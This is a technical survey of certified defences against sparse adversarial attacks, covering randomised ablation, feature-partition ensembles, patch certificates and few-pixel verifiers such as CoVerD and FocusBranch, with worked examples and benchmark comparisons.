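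The information loss comes almost entirely from not marking which values are genuine. If the genuine tenth of the values were marked, the base classifier would receive 0.8 bits per coordinate. Uncertainty about whether each value is genuine removes about 0.47 bits, leaving 0.34 after a small correction. The calculation treats all images as equally likely, which is far from true of photographs, so the ratio of more than two to one is only a rough guide.

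On MNIST, the median certified radius was 8 pixels with ablation and 4 with random replacement. On ImageNet, the radii were 16 and 1, but these figures understate the difference. Lee and colleagues, who used random replacement, count channel values rather than pixels, so a radius of 1 covers only one channel of one pixel.

### Noise for graphs and other sparse data

Ablation and uniform replacement treat every coordinate alike, which works badly when nearly all coordinates are zero. A graph is an extreme case. Its adjacency matrix has one entry for each pair of nodes, equal to 1 if an edge joins them and 0 otherwise. Bojchevski and colleagues give the example of Cora-ML, a network of research papers with 2,810 nodes and an average of six edges per node. Flipping each entry with probability 1% would add about 79,000 random edges, or 28 per node, which would far outnumber the real ones.

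Their noise turns a 1 into a 0 with probability p₋ and a 0 into a 1 with a separate probability p₊, so it can delete most of the real edges while adding very few false ones. In one experiment, they set p₊ to 0.00002 for edges, which by the same count adds only about 160 false edges.

The two rates also make some attacks easier to certify than others. The list of words in each Cora-ML paper is also sparse. Suppose p₋ = 0.6, p₊ = 0.01, and the winning label has 90% of the votes.

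1. If the attacker deletes a word, copies that show it become rare: their probability falls from 0.40 to 0.01. The worst classifier places 0.40 of the label's votes there, and 0.01 survives. The other 0.50 lies in copies without the word, whose total probability rises from 0.60 to 0.99, so this part grows to 0.825. The label keeps at least 83.5% of the votes.
2. If the attacker adds a word, the probability of copies without it falls from 0.99 to 0.60. The worst classifier places all the label's votes there, and the label keeps 0.90 × 0.60/0.99, or 54.5%.

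Because the noise often deletes words but seldom adds them, deleting one more word hardly changes the distribution of copies, while adding one changes it noticeably.

When the attacker alters several coordinates, only those coordinates matter, because the noise acts identically on all the others. Bojchevski and colleagues group the possible copies by how many of the altered coordinates the noise flips. For k altered coordinates this gives k + 1 groups, whatever the size of the graph. The method of Lee and colleagues can need up to (d + 1)² groups, or about 6 × 10¹³ for the edges of Cora-ML.

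The table gives the average certified radius for changes to the words when the base classifier is a graph convolutional network, which labels each node using its own words and those of its neighbours. Each column assumes the attacker makes only one kind of change.

| Randomisation | Words deleted | Words added |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform flipping, 10% | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Ablation, 20% of entries visible | 2.01 | 2.01 |
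| p₋ = 0.6, p₊ = 0.01 | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| p₋ = 0.8, p₊ = 0.01 | 12.65 | 4.94 |

An ordinary sparse attacker can mix additions and deletions, so the smaller of the two numbers limits the ℓ0 radius. The radius therefore grows at most from about 2 changes to 5, which is still a considerable gain.

Edges are harder to protect than words, and added edges are the hardest. Most nodes have so few neighbours that several false edges can outweigh the real ones, and Bojchevski and colleagues conclude that none of the networks they tried is really robust to changes in the graph. Guarantees against deletion improve a great deal if the noise only deletes edges (p₊ = 0). These guarantees are also useful when an attacker has already added false edges to the observed graph, because deleting those edges recovers the clean graph, and a certificate for deletions shows that the clean graph gets the same label.

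### Deleting words at random

For text, the closest equivalent of ablation is RanMASK, which replaces random words with a mask symbol. It certifies robustness to substitutions only, because inserting a word shifts all the later ones. Random deletion avoids this problem by removing words without leaving a gap, so the original text and a version with an inserted word can produce the same shortened copy. The resulting certificate covers edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another.

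If each token is deleted with probability ψ, a copy contains at least one of k substituted tokens with probability 1 − ψᵏ, which replaces Δ. At a deletion rate of 90%, comparison with one half can certify at most six substitutions. A higher rate would certify more, but it would leave too few tokens in a short text. Even at 90%, a 20-token review keeps only two tokens on average, while a 1,000-token article keeps 100.

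*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore raises the deletion rate with the length of the text, so that all texts above a certain length keep about the same number of tokens. If the minimum rate is 90% and the average text has 200 tokens, that number is about 20. The method then deletes about 98% of a 1,000-token article, which raises the ceiling from 6 substitutions to 34.

The proof is harder than with a fixed rate, because inserting or deleting a token changes the text's length and therefore the deletion rate. The same shortened copy then has different probabilities under the original and edited texts, even if it contains none of the edited tokens. Huang and colleagues order the copies by the number of tokens they keep and again look for the worst classifier. Their bound is valid but not necessarily tight.

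They tested two versions on restaurant and film reviews, spam and unreliable news, with the language model RoBERTa as the base classifier. One version uses the rule above, and the other uses training data to tune the deletion rate for each range of text lengths. The mean certified radius was on average more than 50% larger than with RanMASK and a fixed deletion rate, and clean accuracy was at most two points lower. The gains were largest for long texts.

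Huang and colleagues also report that the number of texts covered by the median certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. An increase of that size corresponds to only four or five more edits, because with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and a text of a few hundred, each further edit multiplies the number of reachable texts by roughly ten million.

### Feature groups in malware detection

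In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) hide whole groups of features. They describe each Windows program by 2,381 numerical features, such as byte frequencies and header fields, and put related features together in about 48 groups. To make each randomised copy of a program, they keep 80% of the groups and add Gaussian noise to 10% of the features in those groups. They classify fifty copies and decide by vote whether the program is malicious.

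When random noise affected 40% of the groups, the smoothed classifier's vote still caught 99.6% of the malicious programs, compared with 87.0% for an ordinary classifier. Random noise doesn't show how the classifier handles deliberate attacks, so Giri and colleagues also rewrote real programs with PyMetaEngine, a tool that changes a program's code without changing what it does. The ordinary classifier still caught 99.80% of these and the smoothed one 99.86%, so the attack was too weak to show much of a difference.

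Their certificate is not valid. The paper reports an ℓ2 radius of at most about 0.3 and gives no certified accuracy. It computes the radius with the formula for Gaussian noise on every feature, but the method adds no noise to most visible features. If an attacker changes a single feature, even slightly, about 72% of the copies (0.8 × 0.9) show its exact new value, and a base classifier could in principle react to every one of them. By the same worst-case argument that Jia and colleagues use, even a unanimous vote could then fall to 28%, so the method as described guarantees no radius.

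Plain ablation of groups would give a valid certificate, but not with 80% of them visible, because a single altered group would then appear in far more than half of the copies. If each copy showed five of the 48 groups, the certificate could cover at most five altered groups. These experiments don't show whether a detector could still recognise malware from a tenth of its features.

### Text and images together

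Some inputs combine discrete parts with continuous ones. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies a safety filter that reads a picture and a caption and decides whether the combination is harmful. The attacker appends a few tokens to the caption, a common form of prompt injection (adding text to a model's input to change its behaviour), and slightly changes every pixel of the picture.

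Separate certificates for the text and the picture don't guarantee robustness when both are attacked together. Suppose 90% of the noisy copies are classified as "unsafe", and changing either the text or the picture alone could reduce that to 55%. "Unsafe" would keep its majority after either change, but both together might bring its share below 50%. Delattre and colleagues therefore add both kinds of noise at once and rank the noisy copies by a joint likelihood ratio, which is the product of the ratios for the text and the picture. The Neyman–Pearson lemma then gives the worst case for the combined attack.

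For the appended tokens they prefer random replacement to masking, although masking worked best on images. The filter flags an input as unsafe if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies, or about one in 22,000, look unsafe. With masking, and a 25% chance of hiding each token, three appended tokens are all hidden in only 1.6% of the copies, so the clean input would need more than 98.4% of the votes to get any guarantee. With random replacement, any caption can turn into any other of the same length, so the worst-case share of unsafe-looking copies never falls to zero, and a tiny share is enough for the filter to flag the input. The low threshold also means that the filter flags a harmless input if the base model misclassifies more than one in 22,000 of its noisy copies.

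The main test used 400 picture-caption pairs made from a collection of hateful memes, in which the picture and the caption each look safe on their own. Delattre and colleagues averaged their results over the 100 pairs for which at least one method certified anything. On these, the joint method certified 3.07 appended tokens on average, and an ℓ2 radius of 3.76 for the picture when the attacker may append one token. If the other 300 pairs count as zero, the average is about 0.8 tokens.

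Certified accuracy was 38% for three appended tokens combined with an image change of size 0.5, and close to zero for five or more tokens. When the attacker could change any token in the caption instead of appending new ones, the average certificate fell to 0.33 tokens. Delattre and colleagues attribute this to the prompts, since changing one or two words is often enough to make an unsafe caption safe or a safe one unsafe. Certifying one input took about 500 seconds on a high-end GPU.

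They also applied the method to census records, with a linear classifier and an attacker who can change both numbers and categories. When the attacker could not change any categories, more than 30% of the records had a certificate for a numerical change of size 1.9. When the attacker could change two categories, no record had a certificate for a numerical change larger than 0.75.

### Whether counting changes describes a real attacker

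These certificates count changes, and the count reasonably measures an attacker's power only if each change takes the attacker some effort. That seems roughly true of false links in a social network, where every link may need an account to create it. Separate budgets for adding and deleting edges help here, since Bojchevski and colleagues note that attackers can usually add edges more easily than remove them.

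It is much less true of text. Huang and colleagues call edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning. A spammer can rephrase every sentence or paste in a page of innocent prose, which takes hundreds of edits but almost no effort. Zou and colleagues' 2023 attack on a language model appends a suffix of about 20 tokens, far more than the three or so that the joint certificate covers. Conversely, inserting the single word "not" can reverse the meaning of a review, and a classifier that keeps its label, as the certificate guarantees, is then wrong.

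Programs fit the sparse attack model worst of all, because an attacker can often append thousands of unused bytes to a file without affecting how it runs, and so easily evade a guarantee that covers only a handful of changed bytes. Counting changed features instead of bytes is no easier to interpret, because the appended bytes can shift every entry in a table of byte frequencies at once. Some earlier malware certificates cover patches or appended blocks of bytes instead of scattered changes, which is closer to how attackers modify files.

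## Certificates from classifiers that see separate features

Randomised ablation trains one base classifier and shows it a different random selection of features for each vote. In *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) instead divide the d features once among T models, so that each feature belongs to exactly one model. In this method, called feature partition aggregation, each model trains on every row of the training data but sees only its own columns, and the models vote on the label. An attacker who changes one feature can therefore alter at most one vote.

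### Counting the votes

Suppose the winning label has c₁ votes and the runner-up has c₂. The worst a changed feature can do is move one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The certified radius is therefore half the gap, rounded down:

r = ⌊(c₁ − c₂ − t)/2⌋,

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if the winner would.

For example, suppose 15 models each label an input as cat, dog or frog, and ties go to the label that comes first in the alphabet. If cat gets 7 votes, dog 5 and frog 3, the radius is 1. Changing one vote can produce a 6–6 tie, which cat wins, but changing two can put dog ahead. If dog gets 7 votes and cat 5, the radius is 0, because changing one vote can produce a tie, which cat wins.

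If two changed features belong to the same model, they can affect only one vote. The certificate therefore holds for any number of changed features, as long as they belong to at most r models. If an intruder could take over a whole group of sensors at once, it makes sense to assign that group to a single model.

Vote counting is slightly less favourable for partitioning than for ablation. Suppose each model in the partitioned ensemble sees as many features as an ablated copy shows, so that e = d/T. An attacker who changes k features can then affect k/T of the ensemble's votes. In ablation the share is a little smaller, because some copies show two or more of the changed features. Even a unanimous partitioned ensemble can certify at most about 0.5 · d/e changes, compared with 0.69 · d/e for ablation. If partitioning does better in practice, it must have more accurate voters or a better voting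 rule.

### Adding a run-off

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) proposes a second round of voting between the two labels with the most votes. Every model, including those that first voted for another label, votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. For example, suppose dog gets 7 votes, cat 5 and frog 3. If all three frog models score dog above cat, dog wins the second round 10 to 5, and its lead grows from 2 votes to 5.

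The attacker can now defeat dog in two ways.

1. **Beat dog in the second round.** Two changes leave dog ahead of cat by 8 to 7, so this takes three. The attacker could also take votes from cat to get frog into the second round. But if four of the five cat models prefer dog to frog, dog leads frog by 11 to 4, and frog needs at least four changes to win.
2. **Keep dog out of the second round.** Both rivals have to overtake dog. This also takes three changes: moving two dog votes to frog and one to cat leaves cat with 6, frog with 5 and dog with 4. After only two changes, the most the attacker can achieve is five votes each, and cat and dog advance on the tie rule.

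The radius is the smaller of the two limits. Here dog is safe against any two changed features, while plurality voting certified none.

A recursion gives the second limit for any election. Let a and b be the winner's first-round leads over two rivals, each reduced by 1 if that rival would win a tie. Moving a vote from the winner to one rival cuts that lead by two and the other by one, so the number of changes the winner can withstand is

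D(a, b) = 1 + min{D(a − 2, b − 1), D(a − 1, b − 2)}.

The recursion stops at 0 when neither lead exceeds 1, except that D(1, 1) = 1. In the example, D(1, 4) = 2. The certificate uses the pair of rivals with the smallest D.

A run-off can also shrink the radius if the models that voted for other labels rank the runner-up above the leading label. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's tests, though, the run-off helped at almost every radius and number of models, raising certified accuracy by up to 12.3 percentage points on MNIST and 3.8 on CIFAR-10.

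### A guarantee without sampling that covers the training data

Ablation estimates the vote from a sample, but a partitioned ensemble has only T votes and counts them all, so its certificate is certain. The proof also covers the exact classifier in use, which never has to abstain.

The guarantee of a partitioned ensemble also covers corrupted training data. An intruder who controls a sensor for months can falsify its readings in every training row and in the input to be classified. The false readings reach only one model in the ensemble, and the certificate already allows for the loss of that model's vote. Ablation guarantees nothing against this attack, because its base classifier learns from all the columns.

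The same radius therefore covers evasion (changes to the test input), poisoning (changes to the training data) and backdoor attacks, which combine the two. A feature counts once even if the attacker changes it in both the training data and the test input. An attacker who falsifies sensors 3 and 7 during training and sensors 7 and 12 at test time has changed three features. With 180 models, Hammoudeh and Lowd certified 41.0% of CIFAR-10 test images against changes at any 25 pixel positions. The attacker could alter those positions in all 50,000 training images, or 1.25 million pixels in total.

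This argument holds only if training is deterministic, so that the same data always produce the same model. The features must also stay separate until they reach the models. If a program first scaled each image by its overall brightness, one changed pixel could influence every vote.

The basic guarantee does not cover false training labels. All T models learn from the same labels, so one false label could alter every vote. Hammoudeh and Lowd prove that a false label counts the same as one changed feature if each training row, or at least its label, goes to only one model. They report no experiments with these variants, which give each model less to learn from.

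### Comparison with ablation

The table compares the ensembles with ablation under the tighter analysis of Jia and colleagues. Accuracies are percentages on clean data. "Matched" means that both methods use settings that give the median radius shown in the ablation column.

| Dataset | Median radius, plurality | Median radius, run-off | Median radius, ablation | Matched accuracy, ensemble | Matched accuracy, ablation | Ensemble accuracy at its best radius |
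|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11 | 13 | 10 | 75.0 | 64.7 | 62.4 |
| MNIST | 9 | 12 | 10 | 96.1 | 93.1 | 87.2 |
| Weather | 4 | same | 1 | 85.3 | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| Ames | 3 | same | 1 | 84.6 | 67.2 | 65.5 |

Weather and Ames are tables with 128 and 352 features, used to predict temperature and house price respectively. The ensemble returns the median of its models' predictions, which counts as correct if it is within 3 °C of the true temperature or 15% of the true price. The median is below the upper limit if a majority of the models predict a value below it, and above the lower limit if a majority predict a value above it, so the same counting applies to each limit. A run-off makes no difference because each vote has only two options.

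On MNIST, the ensemble is ahead only because of the run-off, since plurality voting gives a median of 9. Rezaei and colleagues note that a run-off could in principle be added to randomised ensembles too. The ablation results here use a single round, so adding a second might reduce the ensemble's lead.

Medians can also make small differences look large. At 13 changed pixels on CIFAR-10, the ensemble certifies 50.0% of the images and the best ablation setting certifies 47.5%. The difference is larger on MNIST, with 50.5% and 39.4% at 12 pixels. Ames has only 293 test houses, of which 147 have a certified radius of at least 3, and the median would drop to 2 if one fewer did.

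For the two tables, the ensembles used decision trees, while ablation used linear models because its training procedure rules out trees. When the ensembles also use linear models, their medians fall from 4 to 3 on Weather and from 3 to 2 on Ames, still better than ablation's. Neither method helps much on Ames when the attacker can change many features. Always predicting the median price from the training data is correct for 31.4% of the houses under any attack, and at eight changed features neither method beats that by much more than a percentage point.

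Certifying a CIFAR-10 image with the ensemble takes 115 model runs and about 7 milliseconds, compared with 100,000 runs and 5.4 seconds with ablation. But training the 115 models one after another took 17.4 hours, compared with 1.7 hours for an ablation model. At these speeds, the time saved on certification makes up for the extra training time after about 10,500 predictions. The models can also train in parallel, since none depends on another. On Weather, training 31 tree models took under five minutes, while training for ablation took almost an hour and a half.

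The certificates are now large enough to compare with adversarial training. With plurality voting, the 115 models certify 40.0% of CIFAR-10 images against 20 changed pixels. This is fairly close to the upper limit for the adversarially trained sTRADES network, which patch attacks have shown to be at most about 47% under the same budget. But the ensemble is much less accurate on clean images, at 62% compared with 90% for sTRADES.

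### How to divide the features

With 115 models on CIFAR-10, each model has to recognise the object from eight or nine pixels, so the choice of pixels matters a lot. Hammoudeh and Lowd got the best results by numbering the pixels row by row and assigning them to the models in turn, which spreads each model's pixels over the whole image. With 25 models, this certified 53.0% of the images against eight changed pixels, compared with 42.5% for a random division. The advantage shrinks as the number of models grows.

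Cutting the image into patches, one per model, did much worse than dividing the pixels at random, because neighbouring pixels carry similar information and many patches miss the object. Assigning pixels to the models in turn can also work badly. With 32 models and an image 32 pixels wide, each model would get a single column. On the Weather dataset, no ordering was consistently better than a random division.

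Any division of the features loses information that depends on several of them together. Suppose the correct label is "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on, and each switch is equally likely to be on or off. A model that sees both switches is always right, but two models that see one switch each can only guess, and no voting rule can recover the missing information. Ablation avoids this particular loss because any two features appear together in some of the copies.

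Accuracy falls steadily as the division gets finer, partly for this reason and partly because each model receives less of the image. A single network that receives every pixel classifies 95.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while 1,024 models with one pixel each classify 35.5% correctly.

Giving each feature to several models would let the models see more combinations of features, but changing one feature could then alter several votes. The exact radius would also be hard to compute. Suppose the attacker needs to flip six votes and each feature feeds three models. Changing two features is enough if they feed six different models that all vote for the winner, but not if they share a model. Finding the smallest sufficient set of features is a form of the set cover problem, which is NP-hard.

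Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore use a lower bound on the radius, which they calculate by adding up the damage from the most harmful groups of features as if no two groups shared a model. With this bound, overlapping random sets raised certified accuracy at eight changed pixels from 42.5% to at most 45.8%. This is below the 53.0% from evenly spread pixels, and the overlapping sets required 1,000 models instead of 25.

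### When the changed pixels form a patch

If the attacker can only change one connected patch, a defence can use that restriction to certify many more images. Levine and Feizi's derandomised smoothing adapts ablation to this case. Each copy of the image shows one square block or one band of columns and hides everything else. Suppose an attacker controls a 3 × 3 patch of an 8 × 8 image. Four randomly chosen pixels include at least one from the patch 46% of the time, but a 2 × 2 block overlaps the patch in only 16 of its 64 possible positions, or 25%.

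The classifier can label every block or band because there are so few, which makes the certificate exact. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 bands, including those that wrap around the edge. If a band is s columns wide and the patch is m columns wide, the patch touches m + s − 1 bands. The winning label is safe if it leads every other label by at least 2(m + s − 1) votes, plus one if the other label would win a tie. With s = 4, Levine and Feizi certified 57.6% of CIFAR-10 images against any 5 × 5 patch, and clean accuracy was 83.8%.

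The guarantee depends heavily on the patch's shape. With bands four columns wide, a patch 24 pixels tall and one pixel wide touches only four bands, so a lead of eight votes is enough. The same patch turned on its side touches 27 bands and would require a lead of 54 votes, which is impossible with only 32 bands.

Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, reduce this dependence with BagCert, a network that produces a separate vote at each position of the image. With their best setting, each vote depends on a 7 × 7 neighbourhood, so a 5 × 5 patch can affect 121 of the 1,024 votes, and a 24 × 1 patch can affect at most 210 in either orientation. One run of the network produces all the votes, and BagCert certified the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 43 seconds.

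The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. The first two columns of figures cover all eight rectangles with an area of 24 pixels.

| Defence | Worst rectangle | Best rectangle | 5 × 5 square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature partition, run-off, 180 models | 41.6 | 41.6 | 41.0 |
| Randomised ablation | 37.3 | 37.3 | 36.4 |
| Derandomised smoothing | 0.0 | 72.7 | 57.7 |
| BagCert | 43.1 | 60.2 | 60.0 |

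BagCert's worst-case accuracy is only 1.5 points higher than that of the partitioned ensemble, whose guarantee also covers scattered pixels, several patches and corrupted training data. But BagCert classifies about 86% of clean images correctly, compared with 58% and 56% for ensembles of 165 and 185 models, so it is the better choice for someone who expects a single patch.

Patch certificates have improved much since then. For patches covering about 2% of an ImageNet photograph, Levine and Feizi certified 13.9% of images in 2020, and Metzen and Yatsura certified 22.9% a year later. *CertMask* (2025) reports 75.5% robust accuracy with a vision transformer for patches of the same relative size, up from 64.9% for the strongest earlier transformer-based defence. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) certifies 70.1% of ImageNet photographs with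 a transformer, but it guarantees only that the system will detect a harmful patch, not that it will recover the right label.

Many newer defences mask one region of the image at a time, using enough positions that at least one mask covers the whole patch wherever it lies. *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) lists masking and derandomised smoothing as the two main families. A mask that can hide a 5 × 5 patch cannot hide 24 pixels scattered across the image, so the gains from masking do not carry over to general sparse attacks. Even real patches may not fit under a single mask. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) points out that artefacts in medical images can be irregular, overlap or appear in several places at once.

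## Proving that an ordinary network withstands few-pixel changes

Verification works on an existing network, whereas getting a guarantee from randomised ablation or feature partitioning means replacing the network with a classifier that votes. A program called a verifier takes the network, an image and a number k, and tries to prove that no change to k pixels alters the label. The network keeps its accuracy and still needs only one run per prediction, but each image needs its own proof, which can take from a fraction of a second to hours.

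A verifier is sound if every network it certifies as robust is robust. It is complete if, given enough time, it finds either a proof of robustness or an adversarial example in every case. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown" for a robust network. Fast verifiers are usually sound but incomplete, and complete ones are slow. The main tools for sparse attacks therefore use a fast method where it succeeds and a complete one for the remaining cases.

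### Bounding a network with straight lines

The fast method is linear bound propagation. A ReLU network alternates weighted sums, which are linear, with ReLUs, which are not. The method encloses each ReLU between two straight lines and works through the network layer by layer:

1. Find a range from a to b that contains the ReLU's input z for every permitted image.
2. If the range lies entirely above or below zero, the ReLU is already linear there. Otherwise, take the line b(z − a)/(b − a) as an upper bound, and either 0 or z as a lower bound.
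3. Substitute these lines into the next weighted sum, and work back to the input. This gives a lower and an upper bound that are both weighted sums of pixel values.
4. Find the minimum of the lower bound and the maximum of the upper one over all permitted images. These are the range for the next ReLU.

At the output, the method bounds the score of the correct class minus the score of each rival. If every lower bound is positive, the label cannot change.

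Only step 4 depends on the kind of attack. For a sparse attack, we find the minimum with the rule for linear classifiers, subtracting the k largest single-pixel drops from the value at the original image. A colour pixel's drop is the sum of the drops in its three channels, since the attacker can set each channel to its worst value independently.

*Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) gives an example of a small network with three inputs between −1 and 1. The original input is (−0.3, 0, 0.65), and the attacker may change two coordinates. One hidden unit computes 2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃, which is 3.95 at the original input. Changing the first, second or third coordinate alone can lower this value by at most 1.4, 3 or 11.55 respectively, so the attacker can bring it down to 3.95 − 3 − 11.55 = −10.6 by changing the last two. The table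 compares this with two larger sets of permitted inputs. The box lets all three coordinates change, and the ℓ1-like polytope limits the total change but not the change to each coordinate.

| Permitted inputs | Lowest value | Highest value | Largest error of the upper line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | −12.0 | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| ℓ1-like polytope | −19.15 | 9.95 | 6.5 |
| ℓ0 ball, k = 2 | −10.6 | 9.55 | 5.0 |

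A narrower range also makes the lines that bound the ReLU fit more closely, so the improvement carries over to later layers. In this network, the aim is to prove that the output is never negative. The ℓ0 ball gives a lower bound of 0.05, which is enough. The box gives −1, which is too low, and the polytope also fails to prove it.

### The convex hull of the ℓ0 ball

The polytope in the table comes from a theorem about the convex hull of the ℓ0 ball. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen measure how far a pixel has moved as a share of the distance to the end of its range in that direction. For example, a grey pixel with the value 0.2 has moved by a half if it rises to 0.6 or falls to 0.1. They prove that the convex hull contains exactly the images that meet two conditions:

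- Every pixel stays within its range. These images form the bounding box.
- The shares add up to at most k. These images form a polytope like the ℓ1 ball, but stretched by different amounts in different directions.

For colour images, a pixel's share is the largest share among its channels.

If inputs have two coordinates, each between −1 and 1, the original input is at the centre, and k = 1, then the ℓ0 ball is a plus sign. Its convex hull is the diamond whose corners are the plus sign's four tips. This diamond lies inside the box, so the first condition is redundant here.

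With three coordinates and k = 2, the ℓ0 ball is three squares that cross at the centre of a cube. The polytope is an octahedron whose six tips stick out of the cube, because it lets one coordinate move by twice its permitted distance. Cutting off the tips leaves the convex hull, a solid with 12 corners. The hull's volume is 6.7, compared with 8 for the cube and 10.7 for the octahedron.

The polytope's tips have almost no volume in high dimensions. For 784 pixels and k = 5, the polytope is larger than the convex hull by only about one part in 10⁷³. It is still a poor substitute for the hull, because a linear function reaches its minimum at a corner, and at a tip one pixel has changed by five times the allowed amount. The resulting bound subtracts k times the largest drop instead of the sum of the k largest drops. In tests on subsets of pixels with k above 4, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen found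 that even the box did better than the polytope.

A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull, so a better convex description of the attack cannot improve on the sum of the k largest drops in step 4. The remaining error, which is often large, comes from replacing ReLUs with straight lines. On the first 100 MNIST test images, one fully connected network (each unit receives input from the whole previous layer) was robust to any one-pixel change on 97, and linear bounds alone proved this for 94. For a small convolutional network, they proved robustness for 36 out of 95. They proved it for no images on the largest MNIST network, or on any of the three networks trained on CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey images of clothing.

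### Covering many pixel sets with a few larger ones

The bounds become tighter if the verifier divides the ℓ0 ball into smaller parts and handles each separately. Checking each set of five pixels in an MNIST image would take 2.4 trillion proofs. Calzone (Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen, SPLASH 2023) avoids this by proving robustness for larger sets. If the label stays the same however the pixels in a set of 50 change, it also stays the same when only five of them change. Calzone was the first sound and complete verifier for sparse attacks.

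The larger sets have to include every possible choice of k pixels. A covering design is a collection of sets, called blocks, with this property. For example, suppose an image has seven pixels and the attacker may change two. There are 21 pairs, but these seven blocks contain them all:

{1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {1,6,7}, {2,4,6}, {2,5,7}, {3,4,7}, {3,5,6}

Seven proofs can therefore replace 21. If one block fails, the verifier has to check only the three pairs inside it.

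The savings are much greater for real images. A block of 50 pixels contains about 2.1 million sets of five, so covering an MNIST image takes at least 1.15 million blocks. With blocks of 100 pixels, the minimum falls to about 32,000, but larger blocks are harder to prove robust. Actual designs need more blocks than these minimums because their blocks overlap.

Calzone first runs a fast verifier on random blocks of different sizes to estimate how often it succeeds and how long it takes. It then chooses the block sizes that should minimise the total time. If the verifier fails on a block, Calzone covers that block with smaller ones and runs the verifier on those. If the verifier fails on a block of exactly k pixels, an exact solver determines whether an adversarial example exists.

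CoVerD, from *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024), allows blocks of different sizes in one design. The most efficient designs exist only for certain numbers of points, so CoVerD takes one with more points than the image has pixels and deletes the surplus. Deleting point 7 from the example leaves four blocks of three pixels and three blocks of two, which still cover every pair of the remaining six pixels. CoVerD predicts the mix of block sizes for many candidate designs without constructing them, then builds only the most promising one. On average, verification with CoVerD was up to 5.1 times faster than with Calzone.

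Both tools check each block as a box, so they allow all the pixels in a block of 100 to change at once, although the attacker can change only five. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen replaced the box with the ℓ0 ball inside the block. Larger blocks then pass verification, which reduces the number of calls to the fast verifier, which could reach about a million per image. On CoVerD's hardest benchmarks, with eight GPUs and a limit of five hours per image, the change made verification of robust images 1.24 to 7.07 times faster, depending on the network. These ratios exclude images on which the original CoVerD always ran out of time.

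### FocusBranch: fixing only some of the changed pixels

In CoVerD, a block has to contain all the changed pixels. FocusBranch, which Deng and colleagues published in November 2026, can also divide the problem by where only some of them lie. Each part is a node with a focus set S and a level l. A node covers every permitted change that alters at most k − l pixels outside S. If the attacker uses the whole budget of k pixels, at least l of them must be in S.

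For example, suppose an image has eight pixels, k = 4, S = {1, 3, 7, 8} and l = 2. The node covers a change to pixels 1, 3, 5 and 6, because only two of them lie outside S. It does not cover a change to 2, 4, 5 and 7, because three do.

FocusBranch begins with a node that covers the whole ℓ0 ball. If a node's bound is not good enough, FocusBranch splits the node in one of two ways.

- **If S has more than l pixels**, it covers S with smaller blocks that together contain every choice of l pixels from S. The level stays the same. The node above can be split into nodes with the focus sets {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8}, all at level 2.
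- **If S has exactly l pixels**, it adds one more pixel to S and raises the level by one, in every possible way. A node with S = {1, 3} at level 2 becomes six nodes at level 3, one for each of the other pixels.

Proving a node safe at a low level can save a lot of work. An MNIST image has 306,936 pairs of pixels. With k = 5, proving the level 2 node for one pair safe rules out every attack on those two pixels and any three others, or about 79 million sets of five. If all the pairs are safe, the proof is complete. Otherwise FocusBranch moves on to sets of three, skipping any that contain a safe pair.

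### The bound for a node

The bound for a node comes from the same linear bound propagation, with a different rule in step 4. FocusBranch takes the l largest drops inside S, then the k − l largest among all the remaining pixels. Suppose the eight pixels in the example can cause these drops:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In S | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes |
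| Largest drop | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Over the whole ℓ0 ball, the worst four pixels are 2, 4, 5 and 6, which lower the bound by 3.0. The node requires two pixels from S, so its worst choice is 1 and 7, then 2 and 4, which lower the bound by 2.6. If the linear bound starts at 2.8, the node is safe even though the bound for the whole ball is negative. Deng and colleagues prove that choosing pixels this way gives the exact minimum of a linear function over the node. FocusBranch does this at every layer, which also tightens the linear bounds on the ReLUs.

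### Choosing a plan and finishing the proof

The best starting level depends on the network and the image. A low level has few nodes, but each covers so many changes that its bound may fail. At the highest level, k, FocusBranch works like CoVerD with the ℓ0 bounds. A run has four stages:

1. Sample nodes at every level and with focus sets of many sizes, and record how often the bound succeeds and how long it takes. In the main experiments, this meant up to 800 nodes for each combination of size and level when S had more than l pixels.
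2. Estimate the total time for each starting level, including the best sequence of block sizes, and choose the fastest plan.
3. Bound the nodes in large batches on the GPU, discard the safe ones and split the rest.
4. Send any node that has exactly k pixels in S, is at level k and still has no proof to an exact solver.

The exact solver uses mixed-integer linear programming. It represents the network as linear equations and inequalities, with a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU that could be either active or inactive. It then searches the combinations of these variables' values until it finds an adversarial example or rules one out. Since only k known pixels can change at this stage, the problem is much smaller than the original.

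FocusBranch rarely needs this last stage. It used the solver on 206 of the 2,799 instances (each one image, one network and one budget) that it verified with budgets of three to six pixels. When Deng and colleagues gave the solver the whole problem at once, it verified no instances on convolutional networks and 1,245 on fully connected ones, where FocusBranch verified 1,599.

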